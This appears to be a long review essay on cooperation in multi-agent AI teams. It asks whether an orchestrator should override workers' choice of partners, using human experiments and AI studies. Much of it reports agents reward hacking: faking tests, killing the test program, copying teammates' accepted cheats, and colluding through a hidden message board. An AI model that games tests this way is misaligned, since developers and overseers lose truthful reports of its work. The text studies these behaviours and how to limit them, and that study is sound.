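People also aren't especially good at choosing partners. In *How Social and Nonsocial Context Affects Stay/Leave Decision-Making*, Heijne and Sanfey (2015) gave people partners who all performed equally well at catching falling apples in a computer game. Participants stayed longer with the partners they had been led to expect would be good. A worker told that B is reliable might likewise stay with B for too long, while an orchestrator that reruns B's tests would not need to rely on B's reputation.

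Assigning people to teams can also give them an incentive to contribute. In *Near-Efficient Equilibria in Contribution-Based Competitive Grouping*, Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues analyze a rule that ranks everyone by contribution and then divides the ranking into teams of equal size. Nobody chooses a partner, but everyone knows that contributing more can get them into a team of higher contributors.

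The public goods game from earlier, with teams of four and a factor of 2, shows how this works. (The numbers are not from the paper.) Of eight workers, six contribute 1 unit each and two contribute nothing. The top team has four contributors, who gain 1 each. The bottom team has two contributors, who gain nothing, and two free riders, who gain 1 each. Ties are broken at random, so a contributor has a four in six chance of joining the top team and an expected gain of 0.67. If it stopped contributing, it would join the bottom team and gain 0.5. It therefore keeps contributing, although in a fixed team it would always do better by free riding.

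Neither free rider would do better by switching either, because contributing would lower its expected gain from 1 to 0.79. Six contributors out of eight is therefore stable. A population with no contributors is also stable, because a lone contributor loses 0.5 wherever it goes. An orchestrator that adopted this rule would still have to get most of its workers to start contributing.

The rule also depends on ranking workers by what they really contributed. If the orchestrator ranks them by passed tests, B's fake gets B into the top team. Honest records are harder to get once workers know their purpose, which is why Gächter and Thöni didn't tell their students beforehand.

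### Being stuck with a bad partner

None of these sorting experiments forced people to stay with a partner after asking to leave. Guido and colleagues describe two by Ahn and colleagues that come close. Depending on the rule, participants could move between groups freely, needed a group's approval to enter it, or needed their group's approval to leave.

Restricting entry produced the highest contributions, because rejected applicants contributed more until a group accepted them. Restricting exit was harmful because high contributors couldn't get away from free riders, and people refused permission to leave retaliated by contributing less. This is some of the most direct evidence that overrides reduce cooperation among people. But restricting entry kept groups small, which lowered earnings in the experiment where large groups were more productive.

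Forcing people together sometimes leads them to cooperate. In an experiment by Hauk and Nagel, which Guido and colleagues also review, one player could force another to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many of the forced players eventually cooperated, and Hauk and Nagel concluded that this arrangement was best for cooperation overall. Their results may differ from Ahn's because the forced players had a partner who wanted to play with them, while many of Ahn's trapped players had partners who were exploiting them. An orchestrator might do little harm by overriding B's wish to avoid a demanding reviewer, but more by overriding A's wish to avoid B.

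Evidence from more realistic teamwork is mixed too. Keser and Montmarquette let pairs choose whether to share the pay for their joint work. Pairs that volunteered worked harder than pairs that had no choice, but according to Nosenzo and Tufano, only when both members were equally productive. In *When, and why, do teams benefit from self-selection?*, Fischer, Rilke and Yurtoglu (2023) compared self-selected with randomly assigned pairs of students in two field experiments. Assigned pairs did better when one member could do most of the work, and self-selected pairs did better when both had to contribute. Students who chose their partners tended to choose someone of similar ability, so weaker students had no stronger partner to do most of the work.

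For AI teams, this suggests that assigning partners is less risky when a strong worker can make up for a weak one. If A can rewrite B's order code, the pair may still get the shop built, but A's ability doesn't help if only B has access to the database.

*How, when, and why bad apples spoil the barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) reviews research on how one bad member affects a group. It argues that teammates can try to change the person's behavior or reject the person, but that they need some power to do either. Teammates without that power become defensive and may lose their temper or withdraw from the work, and the whole group suffers. The paper is a review with a proposed model, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage would disappear if teammates could leave.

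### Which of these motives do AI agents have?

Much of this damage depends on feelings such as resentment. A person refused permission to leave may work less hard out of anger. An AI worker probably won't, which prevents one kind of harm but also leaves B's cheating unpunished. People may also cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under identical rules imposed on them. There is little reason to expect this of an AI agent, and Guido and colleagues found no sign of it even among people when they compared ways of forming groups.

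The benefits of sorting depend much less on agents' motives, because an orchestrator can use an agent's record even if the agent doesn't care about its reputation. Sorting works if agents differ in how often they defect, they behave similarly from one job to the next, and their records are accurate.

Incentives are harder to transfer to AI agents. Students in the expulsion experiment had to pay to expel someone, so if they had all been purely selfish and known it, nobody would have voted and the threat would have had no effect. The threat worked because free riding annoyed people. A developer can program an orchestrator to remove every worker it catches free riding, so the orchestrator doesn't need to be annoyed. But the students also responded to the threat because they wanted the money, and it is much less clear what a worker agent wants that an orchestrator could take away.

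Warnings within a job may be the part of the incentive that is most promising to copy. Students who received some votes, but too few to expel them, contributed more in the next round, and the increase was larger the more votes they had received. An agent could respond to a warning while its instance is still running, without needing to remember it afterwards. It is uncertain whether agents would respond, since language models in the punishment experiment described earlier did not contribute more when they could fine each other.

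## Do AI agents treat a known defector differently?

A warning works only if B responds to it, but partner choice also requires A to notice what B did, remember it and avoid B as a result. If A would willingly work with B again, an orchestrator that pairs them removes an option A wouldn't have used. If A judges records so badly that it would drop honest partners as readily as cheats, overriding its choices may improve the team.

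Most relevant experiments measure whether an agent cooperates less with a defector or stops believing a liar. These results show whether the agent distinguishes good partners from bad ones, but not whether it would leave the bad ones.

### Partners with a record

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had language models play four games in which self-interest leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All had instructions to maximize their own points.

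The researchers then changed the rules in several ways. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the four games.

| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| Same partners every round | 59% |
| New partners every round, with their records | 32% |
| New partners every round, with their records and those of their past partners | 23% |
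| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 80% |

The games with new partners resemble blind assignment with an open record, because partners are random and an agent can read what its partner did in the last three rounds but can't refuse to play. In theory, this should deter defection as well as a fixed partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so it lasts five rounds on average. An agent that always cooperates with other cooperators expects 10 points. If it defects in the first round and every later partner defects in response, it expects 3 points from that round and 4 from mutual defection afterwards, for a total of 7.

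Agents punished recent defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Timing may explain some of this, since partners lack a history only in the first round, and agents may have become warier of everyone after that.

Punishment also damages the punisher's own record. If A defects against B because B cheated somebody else, A's next partner sees a defection by A. Agents that could also see past partners' records had a way to tell justified defections from unjustified ones, but they did slightly worse, with overlapping margins of error. Similarly, if A refuses to work with B and an orchestrator's records show only that A turned down a job, A looks unreliable.

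Oddly, reputation worked better in the prisoner's dilemma when the game was likely to end sooner. If agents cooperate to protect their records, reputation should work better in longer games, where a record matters more.

Contracts worked best and needed no record. Each agent proposed a set of payments, then the agents voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winner. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could make a lone defector pay its partner 2 points, so that defecting against a cooperator would earn 1 point instead of the 2 earned by cooperating. An orchestrator could similarly withhold credit for B's order code until A's billing code runs on it, though this would deter B only if B acts to earn credit.

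The mediator followed a plan that the agents knew in advance, such as cooperating only if every agent let it play for them. Its success suggests that agents can cooperate well through an authority, though these agents had voted for the plan and could decline to use the mediator.

Weaker models caused much of the remaining loss. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, fixed partners, mediators and contracts each achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. They couldn't run the same simulation for reputation.

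### After a betrayal

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when a partner betrays them directly. Each agent played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies, some generous and some exploitative. The paper measured how much less often the agent cooperated after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. This drop would be 0.5 for an agent that cooperates 90% of the time after mutual cooperation and 40% after a betrayal.

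After a betrayal, cooperation fell by an average of 0.49 in three models trained to reason before answering. In two ordinary instruction-tuned models, it rose by an average of 0.07, with Gemma's falling by 0.14 and Llama's rising by 0.28. Some models seem to cooperate whatever happens. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round with both fixed and shuffled partners.

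An agent like this Llama model would probably stay with B if it could choose, so being required to work with B makes no difference to it. But the agent also gives B no reason to stop cheating, so someone else has to provide one.

Jung and colleagues also had agents play a single round with a stranger who had a public score for past conduct. Reasoning models were 53 percentage points more likely to cooperate with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models were 37 points more likely. Telling agents that future opponents would see their choice had a much smaller effect, raising cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in instruction-tuned ones. If worker agents behave similarly, a record of past conduct will be more useful for choosing partners than for deterring defection.

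A reminder can make agents more selective. When Jung and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, the gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder had little effect on an instruction-tuned model. All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may not need the reminder.

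### Partners that never contribute

A team's overall level of cooperation is a poor guide to how its members respond to defectors. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a large networked prisoner's dilemma. The best-matching model reproduced the general course of human cooperation, but its agents responded to their neighbors' past choices differently than people did.

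*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested five newer models alongside partners with fixed behavior. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have left. An equal share of the 120 is 20 units per player.

If the other five players never contribute, an agent can't reach the 120-unit target with its own 40 units, so its best response is to contribute nothing. It may need a few rounds to find out what its partners are like. After six rounds, the group can't reach the target even if everyone gives the maximum from then on, unless the agent has given the maximum in every round. The table shows how many units the models contributed on average.

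| Model | Beside copies of itself | Beside five non-contributors | Part given after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT gave less to a group of free riders and stopped when their contributions could no longer help. Qwen gave the free riders much more than it gave a group of its own copies. The prompt didn't tell the agents what to aim for, so they may have treated contributing as their task. A worker may well do the same, and doing more of the work in response to free riding makes free riding more attractive.

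Knowing which choice is better for it may not change what an agent does either. When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT outside the game whether contributing would benefit them at a given level of risk, the models mostly answered correctly. In the game, they contributed nearly the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Likewise, if an orchestrator tells A about B's fake, A may be able to explain why B is a bad partner but still work with B exactly as before.

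Workers can't always catch a defector within a single job. Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds, but if the pool was then one round of equal shares short of the target, it gave nothing in the last round 92% of the time. Five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while six Gemini agents always reached it. The Gemini agents had no reason to suspect Qwen until the last round, when it was too late to respond.

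Someone with records of earlier games could have replaced Qwen or asked the others to give a little extra. Groups of Claude agents could cover the shortfall because they gave slightly more than they needed to. An orchestrator is better placed than a worker to notice a pattern like this if it keeps records between jobs.

### Spotting a liar

A worker can also protect itself by no longer believing a bad partner's reports. In August 2026, Anthropic tested this with a listener that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the listener could identify the liar by noticing which scout kept contradicting the others.

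As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to a perfect listener, so experiments on older models may understate how well current workers could recognize a partner like B.

More suspicion isn't always better. In another experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and the facts that identified the right one were split among them, each known to a single agent. An agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A worker that has seen B fake a test also has decisive information that its teammates lack. They may trust B's passing tests over the worker's warning, or the worker may not press the point.

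### Teaching agents to use a record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their peers' track records, then trained them to do it better. An agent answered a math or coding question after seeing two peers' answers to that question and to five earlier ones. One peer was always right and the other always wrong.

The researchers then swapped the two peers in the final round, so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A small Qwen model that had received ordinary training and could see its peers' reasoning fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on math, and it improved slightly on coding. An agent that relied on the record should have fallen much further, so the model was mostly judging the answers and ignoring who gave them.

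That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the peer with the bad record was right this time. But it gives no protection from a partner whose bad work looks good, such as B, whose code passes its test.

Zhou and colleagues addressed this by splitting the judgment into two stages. The agent first sees only the record and writes an assessment of each peer, then sees the new answers together with that assessment. The researchers also rewarded the agent during training for naming the reliable peer, and its accuracy rose to 100% in both subjects. The same reward made the agent less accurate when it saw the record and the new answers together, because it learned to guess from the new answers which peer was reliable.

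Larger models benefited from assessing their peers even without training. With one honest peer and three deceptive ones, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 88% to 99% when it assessed its peers first. But this also made the model easier to fool, and its accuracy fell by more than 40% when the researchers replaced the reliable peer with an unreliable one. A partner can therefore cheat a worker that trusts records by doing many jobs honestly and then faking one.

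### Agents that pick and drop their partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents drop partners. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents, some prosocial and some self-interested, played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each game, each agent described its partner's reputation, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep that partner. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

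Agents with this system cooperated 93% of the time in the last five rounds, compared with 90% without gossip and 9% with neither gossip nor reputations. Two other scenarios, one about saving energy and one about investments, showed the same pattern. In the runs that Ren and colleagues mapped, cooperators clustered together and isolated the agents with bad reputations.

This is weaker support for partner choice than it looks, because the agents without reputations also formed their own networks. The comparison shows what reputations add, but it can't show what happens when agents lose the power to choose partners. Each agent also had to assess its own reputation, which may have encouraged it to cooperate even if no partner would have left it. About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, so workers that relied on gossip might never hear about B's fake.

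An experiment with older and smaller models suggests that agents may not avoid defectors. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight agents play a public goods game with the partners they were connected to. Between rounds, an agent could drop a partner or add a new one, based on what the other agent had just done. In groups with two agents on each of four models, the Phi 3 agents cooperated the least.

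In the most densely connected of these groups, Phi 3 cooperated only 28% of the time. Yet agents were connected to an average of 6.5 of the seven others, so 26 of the 28 possible connections existed. The other six agents must therefore have kept about ten or more of their twelve connections to the two Phi 3 agents. If they had dropped all twelve, the average could not have been higher than 4.

The agents may have had too few opportunities to drop Phi 3, because the program chose at random which connection an agent could reconsider. Fardnia and colleagues don't report how often agents dropped defectors, and they didn't include groups with fixed partners for comparison.

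Other experiments involve choosing or removing partners but have little to do with defection. According to *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents in most studies of their social networks pick partners from a list, and some of the resulting networks closely resemble human ones. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a game in which agents vote to remove each other and must vote against somebody every round, even if nobody has done anything wrong. None of these experiments compares partners that agents chose with the same partners imposed on them.

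### Who should keep the record?

Workers and the orchestrator should probably both contribute to the record of defections, since each can see some that the other misses. But the orchestrator may be as easy to deceive as its workers, and a mistake in its record affects every team it forms.

Recording every accusation from the orchestrator and the workers would produce an unreliable record. Suppose 10 of 100 submissions contain faked work. The orchestrator's checks catch 40% of the fakes, workers report 30% of them, and each wrongly accuses 5% of the honest submissions. If these judgments are independent, the record will contain about 6 correct accusations and 9 false ones.

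It would be better to treat a worker's complaint as a reason to rerun the tests, and to record a defection only if the rerun confirms it. Workers should be able to read the record and dispute it, since an orchestrator may have reasons to overlook a fake. Whoever uses the record should assess B before looking at its latest submission, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did. They should still check the work of partners with good records.

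How much an orchestrator loses by overriding a worker's choice of partner depends on the worker's model. If A's model keeps cooperating after a betrayal, A's willingness to work with B is weak evidence that B is honest, so the orchestrator loses little by ignoring A's preference. If A's model is good at recognizing liars, A's refusal is evidence against B, and the orchestrator should find out why A refused before insisting on the pairing.

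## Does working beside a defector spread the defection?

If an orchestrator pairs A with B, A might also start to copy B. The orchestrator could then have two workers that fake tests, and A could keep faking them on its next team. The damage from an override would depend on how easily cheating spreads, as well as on how much A loses by working with B.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Every agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions banned changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. Agents could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct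 code that failed it, or they could cheat by making it pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, they cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

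### How much one cheat adds

Seeing a cheat explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

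The gap between 94% and 4% probably comes from live teams, where the agents themselves determined which records contained cheats. If so, it has a different weakness. Solutions to some problems are easier to fake, so teams working on those problems would have cheated more, and had more cheats to look at, even if seeing cheats had no effect.

Vaid avoided both difficulties by planting the cheats, so that records differed only in how many they contained.

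| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single cheating teammate has a very large effect on an agent, and two more add little. If agent A already works with one cheating teammate, adding a second probably won't make A's behavior much worse.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

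### Permission or method

Vaid considers two explanations. The first is that the agent takes the acceptance of a teammate's cheating as permission to cheat. People follow rules less when they see others break them with approval, and a language model trained on human writing may do the same. The second is that the agent learns how to cheat from the record. Every honest solution fails the faulty test, and the teammate's cheat shows the agent code that passes.

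If agents cheat because they think it is permitted, they should cheat more when they learn that cheating is accepted, even if nobody shows them how. Agents did cheat more after reading the acceptance sentence, with no code to copy. (They could also learn from the sentence what counted as success, which isn't quite the same as permission.) Agents should also respond to how a cheat is labeled, and they did. When Vaid added one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

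Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice. Vaid therefore examined the internal activations of one of the open models, Llama 3.1 8B, using a probe trained to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The confidence intervals overlap substantially, so this result adds only a little evidence.

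If cheating spreads through the method, agents should copy a cheat whatever its label, and most did copy one that the record labeled as rejected. An anonymous snippet of working cheat code raised the number of single agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference. The form of the code also mattered, as agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. In the first experiment, however, every cheater wrote its own code instead of pasting the example.

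Both explanations seem to be partly right. Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in the record, 68% after seeing one whose acceptance had been reversed, and 96% after seeing one that was still accepted. The example seems to add about 24 percentage points and its acceptance another 28, though this split is rough because the figures come from different experiments. A cleaner test would be to tell agents that a teammate's cheat had been accepted without showing them the code.

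Neither explanation accounts for the cheating in teams whose record held only six honest submissions, all of which had failed. In those teams, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. These agents had seen no cheating and no sign that anyone approved of it, only that honest work wasn't passing. An orchestrator can reduce this pressure by admitting that a test is broken. When Vaid added such a note to a record with an accepted cheat, copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for Luna.

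### Catching the cheat and warning the team

Correctly labeling a cheat doesn't always stop other workers from cheating. In one experiment Vaid replaced the automatic labels with a reviewer agent that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 workers that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The reviewer and the workers ran on the same model, so the workers could presumably have recognized the code as a cheat. If an orchestrator catches B's fake and marks it as rejected, A may therefore still cheat if it can open the file.

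Warnings from honest agents worked better, but their effect depended on where and when they appeared. With one unlabeled cheat in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning about an unlabeled cheat. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record barely helped, with 78 of 84 agents still copying the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

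Agents copied the cheater's approach about as often when it endorsed that approach in the chat (53 of 84) as when it said nothing (54 of 84). So A would only need to see B's code to pick up the cheating, even if B never encouraged it.

### Does the habit follow the worker?

Whether A would carry B's habit to another team depends on what A remembers. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation as the first, but with an empty record. On this second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

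In another version, a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%, so starting each job with a fresh instance seems to prevent most of the carry-over. An orchestrator that keeps its workers running so they can build up experience loses this protection.

### Networks of 256 agents

To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Nothing in the record was labeled as accepted or rejected.

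On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When the planted honest agents posted warnings instead of staying silent, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds, compared with 30%.

On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though these networks also had a planted cheater. Vaid doesn't explain the difference. Cheating may have been harder or less tempting on that problem. Either way, the 44% rate can't be treated as a general property of agent teams.

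Real cases are harder to interpret because the agents exposed to cheating may already have been inclined to cheat. In the OpenAI incident in which agents coordinated through a hidden message board, Anderson notes that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. The board may have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. Vaid's planted cheats avoid this problem because the agents that saw them hadn't been looking for ways to cheat.

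### Agents trained to cheat

Vaid's agents were ordinary released models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, instead started with agents that had learned to cheat during training. They trained small open models on documents about how test software can be fooled, then rewarded them for passing tests. One model, based on Qwen, mostly learned to submit an extra file that made failed tests show up as passed. Another, based on Gemma, mostly learned to shut down the test program before it had checked anything. (Vaid also cites Muralimohan, Patil and colleagues' *When verification becomes a training signal* (2026), another study of transmission in which the researchers first induced one agent to cheat.)

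Hu and colleagues then gave 14 other models a few of these submissions as examples from the team's library. The examples came from other tasks and had all passed the tests. The table shows results for five models that saw three of the Qwen agent's submissions. The second column covers only tasks that the model failed on its first attempt, after which it could see the test results and try again.

| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after a failed first attempt |
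|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 26.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 14.5% |

Cheating can evidently spread from a weak model to a much stronger one. GPT-5.5 seems almost unaffected by a cheating teammate until it fails, so a test that stopped at the first attempt would have missed most of its cheating.

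The models rank in roughly the reverse order from Vaid's study, where the OpenAI models copied cheats and the Claude model refused. The two studies used different versions of the models, and Vaid's instructions explicitly banned cheating, while the prompt that Hu and colleagues gave these models didn't mention it. A model's maker is therefore a poor guide to whether A will copy B, and developers who want to know should test A's model with the instructions it will actually get.

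Cheating also spread from planner to coder. When the Qwen agent planned the work and a clean model wrote the code, the coder cheated on up to 41% of problems, depending on the model and on whether the planner could revise its plan. Coders almost never cheated when the planner was honest. Claude Opus 5 followed the cheating planner on no more than 2.9% of problems. So an orchestrator that puts B in charge of planning may spread B's methods even if no one sees B's code.

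Defection can also spread through shared storage. Hu and colleagues found that some models picked up cheats from a common memory of past submissions, including Claude Opus 4.7 in 28.7% of its submissions. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that faked proofs spread in a real swarm of mathematics agents through a library that automatically stored every accepted proof.

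### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose each agent sees k passing submissions from the agent before it, and a small share x of these are cheats. The chance that one of the k examples is a cheat is then about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u the chance that it passes the tests when it has seen none. For every u submissions that pass without cheating, there will be about kxθ that cheat, so the share of cheats is multiplied at each step by

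R = kθ/u

Cheating spreads if R, the average number of new cheats that each cheat leads to, is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five examples and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. If agents pass 80% of the tasks without cheating, R is about 0.6 and the cheat disappears. If the tasks are harder and agents pass only 30%, R is about 1.7 and the cheat spreads, because agents have fewer honest solutions to see instead.

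The experiments roughly fit this pattern. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the Gemma agent started a cheat and left after the first step. The cheat died out on the full set of tasks but still grew on hard ones. Later agents added comments justifying it. R was 3.4 when the examples contained such comments (with a wide confidence interval, from 1.4 to 6.3) and below 1 when they didn't. The researchers then mixed correct solutions into the pool of examples. Their formula predicted that cheating would stop growing once these added solutions made up about 53% of the candidate submissions. Cheating persisted at 36% and died out at both 53% and 69%.

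A reviewer that blocks cheats also lowers R. With R at 3.4, it has to pass cheats less than 29% as often as other working submissions to stop the spread. Vaid's reviewer approved under 1% of cheats, so it would easily have been strict enough. But the formula assumes that the next agent never sees rejected work, and Vaid's workers could read the rejected code. That probably explains why the reviewer did so little good. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help a lot, though Vaid hasn't tested whether it would stop the spread.

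### Fixed teams and rotated teams

Suppose an orchestrator has 12 workers and only one of them, B, cheats. If B stays in a fixed team of four, it exposes 3 other workers to its cheating. If the orchestrator rotates the teams until everyone has worked with B, all 11 others are exposed.

At the rates from Vaid's networks, exposed workers cheat 44% of the time and the rest 2%. The fixed team exposes 3 workers and leaves 8 unexposed, which would lead to about 1.5 new cheats (3 × 0.44 + 8 × 0.02). Full rotation exposes all 11 and would lead to about 4.8 (11 × 0.44). Other experiments give different rates, and under some of them rotation looks much less dangerous.

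| Where the rates come from | Cheating if exposed | Cheating if not | New cheats, fixed team | New cheats, full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, first problem | 44% | 2% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Networks, second problem | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted cheat in a team's record | 94% | 4% | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| New problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| New problem, fresh agent with notes | 39% | 32% | 3.7 | 4.3 |

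The calculation assumes that each of the other workers makes one decision, that every teammate reads B's code, and that workers who copy B don't expose anyone else. It also treats one cheating teammate as equivalent to "at least one" cheating neighbor in the networks, where some agents had several. B needs at least four jobs to work with all 11 others in teams of four, so exposing them all requires B to keep cheating or each new team to receive its old code. An orchestrator that gives each new team an empty folder and fresh agents would expose far fewer workers than the rotation figures suggest.

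Vaid's networks provide a weak direct test. In some, an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors, as in a fixed team. In others, Vaid reshuffled the links so that an agent's neighbors were seldom linked to each other, which is closer to rotation. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the reshuffled ones. The direction fits the calculation, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

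With several defectors, grouping matters more. If 3 of the 12 workers cheat and the orchestrator puts one in each team, all nine honest workers are exposed, which gives about 4.0 new cheats at the network rates. If it puts all three in the same team, only one honest worker is exposed, and the expected number falls to 0.6. Earlier evidence from people suggested spreading free riders out, because free riders respond better to punishment from cooperators. Contagion is a reason to group defectors together when they are AI agents, at least when teammates can read each other's code.

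An orchestrator that relies on test results may do neither. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators assign each task to one of four coders after seeing the coders' past submissions and pass rates. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same model in its place, even without information about size or cost. As B gets more jobs because its fakes pass, more workers see its code.

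### Would a chosen partner spread less?

None of these experiments let agents choose their partners or forced an agent to stay with a partner it had tried to leave. Agents encountered cheating through shared records, example code and plans. The experiments show that contact with a cheater can spread cheating, so overriding an agent's choice of partner can do harm by creating contact that would not otherwise have happened. A partner the agent had chosen freely might spread cheating just as much.

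Partner choice may not prevent much exposure either. A usually learns that B cheats by seeing B's work, by which time A has already been exposed. If A leaves and keeps its conversation history, it may take B's method to its next partner. B also needs a new partner, and if it changes partners after every job, it exposes as many workers as full rotation would.

A could avoid B from the start by checking B's record, but a record that lets workers read each other's old code closely resembles the one through which cheating spread in Vaid's teams. Workers that choose their own partners would be safer seeing only a short verdict on each teammate, though nobody seems to have tested whether verdicts alone also spread cheating. An orchestrator that makes the assignments could read the full record and keep it from the workers.

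## Does separating partners stop collusion?

Partner choice could let A get away from B, but it could also let B find a reviewer that approves its faked tests. That risk is probably the best argument for letting an orchestrator override its workers' choices.

### Lying together for money

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested how readily two people will lie together. One member of each pair rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw that report, then rolled a die and reported too. If the numbers matched, each player got that number in euros; otherwise, neither got anything. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main version reported a match 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported a match 55% of the time.

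The researchers assigned these pairs, so assignment alone doesn't prevent collusion. Assigned partners may even corrupt each other. Five of the first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners matched them every time. Only five of the other 15 second players matched their partners every time.

Changing the second player's pay helped more. When that player got €1 regardless of the numbers, reported matches fell to about 42%, and the extra money the experimenters paid out because of lying fell by 78%. An orchestrator could similarly give a reviewer the same credit whether or not the code it reviews passes.

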